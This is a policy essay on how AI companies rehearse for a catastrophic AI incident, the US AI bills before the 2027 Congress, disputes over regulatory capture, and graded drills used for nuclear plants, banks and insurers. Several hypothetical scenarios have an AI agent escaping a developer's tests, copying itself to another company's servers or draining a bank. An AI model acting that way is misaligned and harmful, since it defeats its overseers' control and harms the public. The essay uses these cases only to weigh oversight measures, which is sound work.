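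Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Balance of power latest*). By 7 November, CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* put them on course for at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and around 256 of the 435 House seats, with some races still undecided. The AI companies' planners had assumed the right result, but their assumption that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down remains untested because the new Congress does not sit until January 2027.

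The planners were right to expect that the Democrats will have trouble moving fast, at least until a catastrophe happens. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats, with 54 seats, need six Republicans. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take about 13 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted for it. A catastrophe might produce those votes, though the Sandy Hook school shooting did not.

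By mid-September, before the election, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senators still expected no movement on that bill, on Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or on a kill switch bill from the Republican John Kennedy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

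The White House can act without waiting for Congress. Its Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The first new rules after a disaster may come from the president, which companies that plan mainly for legislation may not expect.

### The proposals on the table

Hashim and colleagues identify three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, as Reason described in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a rival proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

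| Proposal | Who is behind it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Rely on independent organisations to check models, and set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model, with independent organisations checking it |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Put government evaluators inside companies, set binding standards, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |
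| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican | Require large developers to be able to shut down their models, and let the government order them to |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence |
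| Amodei's outline | The chief executive of Anthropic | Require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

Only the proposed ban comes close to the shutdown that the companies' planners expect. Even Casar said in November that his priority for the next Congress was narrower, a ban on AI that builds better AI. Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act would let the government forbid fully automated AI research, which could have a similar effect.

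The original FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July with Trahan among its cosponsors, was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two December bills, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Congress also left stronger state laws on oil spills in place after the Exxon Valdez. The AI bills changed before any catastrophe, although the summer's incidents and the election probably contributed.

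Anthropic's position is the clearest. Amodei opposes a general pause, so the company presumably opposes the Sanders and Casar bill. His outline overlaps most with the SAFE AI Act, which would also put evaluators inside companies and slow development. The outline's main points do not include the act's broad liability rule, and the company's lawyers would probably object to that rule. The SAFE draft appeared within days of Amodei's essay, too soon for the essay to have inspired it. More likely, both drew on ideas that specialists had been discussing for months, as Kingdon would expect.

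Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since called for standards to keep people in control, and want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. These calls do not amount to endorsing a particular bill. The kill switch has some industry support, but Curi did not name the companies.

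Most of the SAFE AI Act could also take effect too late. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the act's other measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028, well after the period in which industry insiders expect a major event.

### What an exercise adds to lobbying

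Companies can already hire lobbyists to draft amendments and arrange meetings. An exercise can show whether a proposed power would have worked, which a meeting usually can't do. For example, congressional staff could play the officials in the invented payday attack on banks and a power company, with each of these proposals in force.

In the version where the developer runs the model on its own servers, an order to halt the model under the SAFE AI Act or the AI Kill Switch Act could stop the attacker's agents but would also cut off the hospitals. The players could therefore ask for an exemption or a warning period before anyone voted on either bill. The FRONTIER Act's audits and Amodei's controls on training might have improved the developer's safeguards beforehand, but would do little during the weekend.

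In the version with a downloaded model, the power to approve models before release seems the most useful of these powers, but only if the testers had foreseen the danger and the developer was subject to American law. The staff might conclude that they should spend less time on the wording of a shutdown order and more on the defences of small banks and utilities. They might also notice gaps in the drafting. For instance, it is unclear whether a model that helps a criminal has taken an "unintended action" for which its developer is liable.

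However, whoever writes the scenario can steer legislators towards one conclusion. A developer that keeps its models on its own servers might choose the downloadable version, which makes shutdown orders look pointless and open-weight competitors look dangerous. A company that publishes its weights might prefer a scenario in which an agent escapes from a competitor's internal tests. Both scenarios are realistic. The contest over blame that Boin and colleagues describe would then begin before the disaster, and the legislators might not realise that they had heard only one side.

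The American exercise Dark Winter shows how an exercise can shape the laws passed after a disaster. In June 2001, former senior officials acted out a smallpox attack on the United States and ran out of vaccine. Sam Nunn, a former senator who had played the president, described the experience to a House subcommittee in July. That autumn, somebody posted letters containing anthrax, which killed five people. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and smallpox vaccine gives no protection against it. Yet in 2002, Congress passed a bioterrorism law that required the government to stockpile enough smallpox vaccine to meet the country's needs.

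Dark Winter was only one reason. The government had ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine in 2000, and officials had worried about smallpox as a weapon for years. But the exercise gave legislators a vivid picture of a smallpox attack just before a different kind of attack took place. That picture depended on a questionable assumption that each patient would infect ten others, which is more than most estimates from past outbreaks.

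AI companies may find it harder to have such an effect, because they have less credibility than a respected former senator. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers were already coming to see AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies stood to gain from warning that their own systems could endanger humanity. Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry bends public rules towards its own interests.

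Congress could avoid relying on the companies' scenarios by commissioning its own. A committee could ask an independent organisation to test the same bills against three scenarios, such as an attack by a foreign criminal, a model's escape from a developer's own tests and a failure caused mainly by a bank's poor security. The companies could supply engineers to explain what their models can do. A power that helped in all three scenarios would be a good candidate for a law, and members would have seen the case against each explanation of a disaster before they had to choose one in a hurry.

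## Do the exercises serve the companies or the public?

An exercise can serve both the company and the public. If a developer's night staff learn to shut down a model in ten minutes, they can prevent some of the harm to the public and the lawsuits that would follow. The two interests conflict when fixing a problem would be expensive or delay a release, or when the exercise is mainly about who will take the blame. Critics suspect that the companies care most about blame. The little that is publicly known about executives' planning supports that suspicion, but it does not show that the companies neglect other kinds of exercise.

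### The charges and the replies

The executives in Curi's article seem to be preparing more for a backlash than for rescue work. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a 'catastrophic' event insiders call inevitable* (2026) described them as rehearsing how the public and Washington "could rise up against them". The companies' best reply is that they plan for both, and a reporter heard only about the political planning. This is plausible, because a security team practising for a stolen password would not make the news. But if OpenAI also rehearses shutdowns with the hospitals that use its models, it could have told Axios that instead of giving a general statement.

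The companies also keep their results secret. Publishing specific weaknesses, such as which alarm failed, would help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding how many exercises a company held, how many faults it found and how many it has repaired. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock armed attacks on nuclear power plants, and has long kept the details secret while giving Congress a yearly summary that anyone can read.

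A harder criticism to answer is that people who expect a disaster keep building what may cause it. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing a new model roughly every four to six weeks, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an AFP report in The Star. The companies' main reason for continuing is that others would carry on without them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei called stopping "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, and that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. In June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide suspension of frontier development, but only if no competitor used it to get ahead. The companies also expect large benefits from AI. OpenAI compares it to the car, which society made safer with seatbelts and speed limits.

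AI companies argue that they must keep building because their competitors would continue without them. This is a serious argument, because a company that stopped alone would lose its influence while most of the danger remained. It is also convenient, since every developer can say the same about every other. But it only justifies continuing to build AI. A company that expects a disaster and believes it cannot stop building has an unusually strong reason to rehearse with the banks and hospitals that would suffer, and those rehearsals would hardly slow it down in competition with China.

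The last charge is that private briefings let the industry write its own rules. Developers can reply that they know things legislators do not. This is true, but it does not explain why the briefings have to be private, since engineers can explain most of a model's abilities at a public hearing. Developers can also reply that some of them have asked for stricter law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded on the same day for strict limits. This reply has persuaded few of the industry's critics.

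### Critics on the right and the left

The most persistent critic is David Sacks, the former White House adviser. By June he was accusing Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they were worried, and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". When Amodei later proposed new controls on frontier companies, Sacks called the plan regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026, summarizing Axios' reporting).

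Besides criticising policy, Sacks has suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new demands for reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Establishing that would require evidence such as messages between the researcher and the company.

Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models. Liability would give a company a reason to repair faults without letting it help write the rules. The European Union's strict version takes effect on 9 December 2026. But victims can collect only what the company and its insurers are able to pay, so liability is weakest for the disasters that executives say they fear most. Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market debut that its insurance may not cover a catastrophic incident (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover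 a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

Two columnists at the conservative Washington Examiner make related arguments. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business originated the regulations. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Lowe Doescher (2026) argues that Anthropic needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless the company's revenue keeps accelerating.

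On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal, objects to the dangers the companies choose to focus on and points instead to job losses, surveillance and concentrated power, which are already happening. If she is right, even a realistic, well-run exercise about a future blackout could distract legislators from more urgent problems.

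Others think the warnings are aimed at investors. Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising AI hype, said the companies' talk of a slowdown came across as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to address the public backlash. The timing is consistent with this view, since both companies announced preliminary filings to sell shares in early June, as their warnings grew sharper. But OpenAI had been calling for an international AI authority since 2023. A warning about insurance also does little to attract investors, although companies have to disclose such risks, and doing so protects them from lawsuits. The companies' motives are probably mixed. Marcus's criticism also concerns public statements, and a private exercise can't help sell shares unless people outside hear about it.

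### Does regulatory capture describe it?

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that capture comes more easily where technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources, all of which is true of frontier AI.

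*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, which requires that a policy go against the public interest and that industry influence caused it. By that standard, the planning Curi describes is only an attempt at influence, because Congress has not passed any of the bills the companies hope to shape. The removal of yearly audits from California's SB 53 is a better candidate, but someone would have to show that companies caused the removal and that it went against the public interest.

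Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, more than any other channel of influence, while private meetings and other advocacy came up in 13. One expert described companies hosting workshops for policymakers to frame which of AI's harms matter. A tabletop exercise for congressional staff could easily do the same, and more vividly.

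Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American policy. They mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none, which is close to the opposite of what Sacks alleges. The use of regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews. One expert said AI companies were not yet seeking such barriers because their products were not yet profitable, an argument that is weaker now that two of them are selling shares. Another said regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs billions. That is still true of most paperwork, but not of a requirement to be able to switch a model off, which developers of open-weight models cannot meet however much they spend.

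*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) also found mostly resistance to regulation. It identified 27 patterns of capture and 249 cases of them in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international summits between 2023 and 2025. One of the most common patterns was the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The count depends on what writers chose to cover and does not measure how often the influence worked. It also stops before 2026, when several companies began asking for limits.

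Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so the amendments a company's lobbyists request would be better evidence of its position than its chief executive's essays. They also question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, because the accusers may have businesses of their own to protect. That caution applies to Sacks, who is a technology entrepreneur, although he may still be right.

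### Plans that exist to reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that some disaster plans are "fantasy documents", which organisations write to persuade others that they are in control even though nobody knows how to do what the plans promise. For example, oil executives promised to collect 10 million gallons of oil from the sea. The US Postal Service planned to deliver mail after a nuclear war and settled who would replace managers who had died. According to Guillén's (2001) review of the book, members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters.

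Clarke traces these plans to struggles among companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protesters, not simply to lying executives. All of these groups may want a plan to exist. Managers make such a plan believable by likening a rare disaster to a common one. Power companies often repair lines after storms, so they based their plans for nuclear accidents on their storm plans. This comparison makes an unknown danger look like an ordinary risk that somebody has measured and accepted.

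Guillén criticizes Clarke for wavering over whether these plans have no effect or do harm. Guillén suspects they do harm, because staff who believe in a plan become less watchful. But Clarke accepts that realistic planning has reduced the damage in several disasters, so his theory is a reason to test plans rather than stop making them.

The idea of a fantasy document fits the AI companies only in part. Such a document needs an audience, and the executives were planning in private. Executives who consider a disaster inevitable also do not seem to be reassuring themselves. If OpenAI and Anthropic had mainly wanted to reassure people, they probably would not have deleted the promises to hold exercises from their safety frameworks.

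The incident response plans that SB 53 requires large developers to outline in public are a better fit, because they have an audience and no outsider has to see one tested. Developers may also be tempted to make the same kind of comparison as the power companies, because they already have procedures for ordinary cyberattacks. Changing the passwords usually stops an intruder who relies on a stolen one, but it would not stop an AI agent that had already copied itself to another company's servers.

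Publishing an after-action report would not remove the problem, because someone would still have to check whether the company had fixed the weaknesses the exercise found. *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (Birkland, 2009) argues that officials often produce such reports to prove that they have "done something" about a disaster.

### Four things outsiders could check

Outsiders can judge an exercise without knowing an executive's motives. They could start by asking who designed the scenario, because an employee may hesitate to write one in which the company has to withdraw its most profitable model. CISA organised the two exercises of 2024, but OpenAI has not said who writes the scenarios for its own exercises.

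Who attends also matters. OpenAI's exercises seem to involve only its own staff. A hospital representative could tell the staff which patients a shutdown would endanger. But companies can invite friendly guests, so outsiders are most useful when the company doesn't choose them.

The third check is whether the company tells a regulator what faults it found and how it fixed them. No AI company is known to do this, and the laws in California and New York do not require it. Trump has called for "tremendous self-regulation", which would leave each company to assess its own work.

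No company has said that an exercise delayed a release. Leading AI companies tightened restrictions on their models after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, according to *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026), but they were reacting to what a model could do, not to an exercise.

A delay is the hardest of the four to fake, because it costs money. The absence of a delay is weaker evidence, because a company whose exercises go well has no reason to delay, and staff can fix some problems, such as a wrong phone number, in a minute. A fairer test is whether some failures in an exercise would automatically block a release. For example, a company could commit to releasing no model until its night staff had shut down a test copy within the target time.

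### How nuclear plants, banks and insurers do it

Other industries have arrangements that pass more of these checks.

| Arrangement | Who writes the scenario | Which outsiders take part | What the government learns | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' own exercises | Not public | None known | Whatever the company volunteers | Whatever the company decides |
| US nuclear plants' emergency exercises | The operator, which submits it to the NRC beforehand | Federal evaluators, and state and local emergency services | Faults and repairs | More inspections and, in the worst case, a shutdown |
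| The European Central Bank's cyber test of 2024 | The central bank | Bank supervisors | How each bank would respond and recover | Supervisors press the bank to improve |
| Carpenter's proposal for AI disasters | The government | Insurers | Estimated losses, combined and anonymised | Nothing directly |

#### Graded exercises at nuclear plants

Rules that grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island have required American nuclear plants to hold a large emergency exercise about every two years. NRC inspectors assess the operator, and FEMA assesses the state and local authorities. Staff are graded partly on speed. They have 15 minutes to recognise and classify an emergency, and another 15 to notify outside authorities. The NRC publishes how often each plant's staff do this accurately and on time. If a plant's emergency preparations are inadequate and aren't fixed within four months, the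 NRC can shut it down.

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island was a test of this system. Clarke and Charles Perrow used it as an example of an organisation relying on wildly unrealistic plans to justify a risky technology. The local government thought Long Island could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part, so the power company planned to use its own employees. In 1988 an NRC licensing board found that an exercise held two years earlier had exposed fundamental flaws in the plan, which Clarke would call a fantasy document. The NRC still granted a full licence in 1989, though by then the company had agreed to give up the plant. A graded exercise can expose a bad plan, but the regulator must also be willing to act on the result.

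Federal evaluators might arrive at an AI developer one night with an alert that the staff had not seen, and time how long the staff took to cut off a test copy of the model. Such exercises would be affordable. FEMA's part of the nuclear programme has cost more than $30 million a year, or about $600,000 for each of more than 50 sites, and FEMA recovers the money from plant owners. Finding evaluators would be harder, because people who understand frontier models well enough to grade a response can earn far more at the companies.

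Exercises on the nuclear timetable would also be too infrequent for AI developers. A developer that released a model every four to six weeks would release 17 to 26 between exercises, so evaluators would have to return whenever a release changed the controls that staff use in an emergency. Exercises with a standard format also reward staff for learning the format. This matters more with an AI agent, which may do something no one has thought of, than at a reactor, where engineers know most of the ways an accident can develop. If anyone could download the model, evaluators could grade little except the warnings.

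#### A regulator's test for banks

Financial authorities rehearse together in the G7 exercises, but they also test individual banks. In 2024 the European Central Bank gave 109 banks a scenario in which an attacker had got past every defence and damaged the databases of their main systems. All 109 answered detailed questions about how they would respond, and a sample of 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test and receive a visit from supervisors. The central bank gave each bank its own findings and published the general ones.

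Exercises can usefully assume that prevention has failed. AI companies put much of their effort into testing safeguards. A regulator could instead give them a scenario in which the safeguards are already broken and an AI agent is moving money out of a bank. Every large developer would describe its response, and a few would have to demonstrate it.

Most of the cost would be staff. The European Central Bank already had teams that supervised these banks all year and knew their systems. The United States has no equivalent for AI developers, so it would need to hire permanent staff for a test of this kind before anyone wrote a scenario. The test would also miss failures between organisations. A developer and a bank could each pass and still not know how to reach each other. Questionnaires favour companies with good paperwork, so regulators should spend most of their time on the demonstrations.

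#### Pricing an AI disaster

In August 2026, Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies regulation, and his colleagues proposed a different check that would copy part of the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Congress created the program in 2002 to share the cost of extreme attacks between insurers and the government. Since 2016, the Treasury has included an imaginary attack in an annual data request and asked insurers to estimate the losses. All but the smallest insurers have had to answer since 2017, and at least 90% do.

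The scenarios are specific. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. Insurers receive the coordinates of the crash and assumptions about how long the cloud service takes to return, up to 168 hours. They estimate the total losses and divide them between themselves and the government. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated losses exceeded $240 billion.

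Carpenter and colleagues want the government to do the same for AI disasters. War games already produce scenarios for such disasters, but they seldom include a damage estimate from underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues expect the exercise to calm some fears and raise others, since underwriters would give little weight to the least plausible scenarios. Even a rough estimate could show which countermeasures are worth buying now.

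*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Writing a scenario moves an event from the third group to the second, where insurers can start to price the risk. The people who write the scenarios should be independent of those who price the risks. This independence would also answer the complaint that AI companies choose which disasters they rehearse.

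The proposal would cost little, since the whole terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year, not counting the insurers' own work. Because firms must answer, it would also reach many more of them than a voluntary exercise does. More than 700 companies took part in 2017, by one estimate, compared with 57 in a similar exercise at the Lloyd's insurance market in 2023.

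The price could still be badly wrong. AI disasters may be global, and one may set off another, whereas the terrorism scenarios mostly concern a few places on one day. The estimate also omits events that nobody has imagined, which *Dark Speculation* treats as the central difficulty. Insurers are also withdrawing from AI risks, as Allen (2026) describes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. If their policies exclude damage by AI, their estimates of what they would have to pay may fall while the public's losses stay the same, so the Treasury would need to ask about uninsured losses too.

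The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would go further and require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would then have their own money at stake when they judged a developer's safety, unlike an auditor whom the developer hires and can replace. That would give developers a direct reason to repair faults. But Anthropic warns in its filing that a catastrophe may be too large for any single insurer to cover, so the government would probably have to carry the largest losses, as it does for terrorism.

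Carpenter's exercise would ask insurers what a disaster would cost, but it wouldn't require developers to show that they could stop one. The government could test both by giving insurers and developers the same scenario. Suppose that insurers estimated the damage from an AI agent's attack on payments at $2 billion after three hours and $40 billion after three days. If a graded drill then found that a developer needed three days to cut the agent off, Congress and the company's board would know roughly how much that weakness could cost, and the company would find it harder to argue that fixing it was too expensive.
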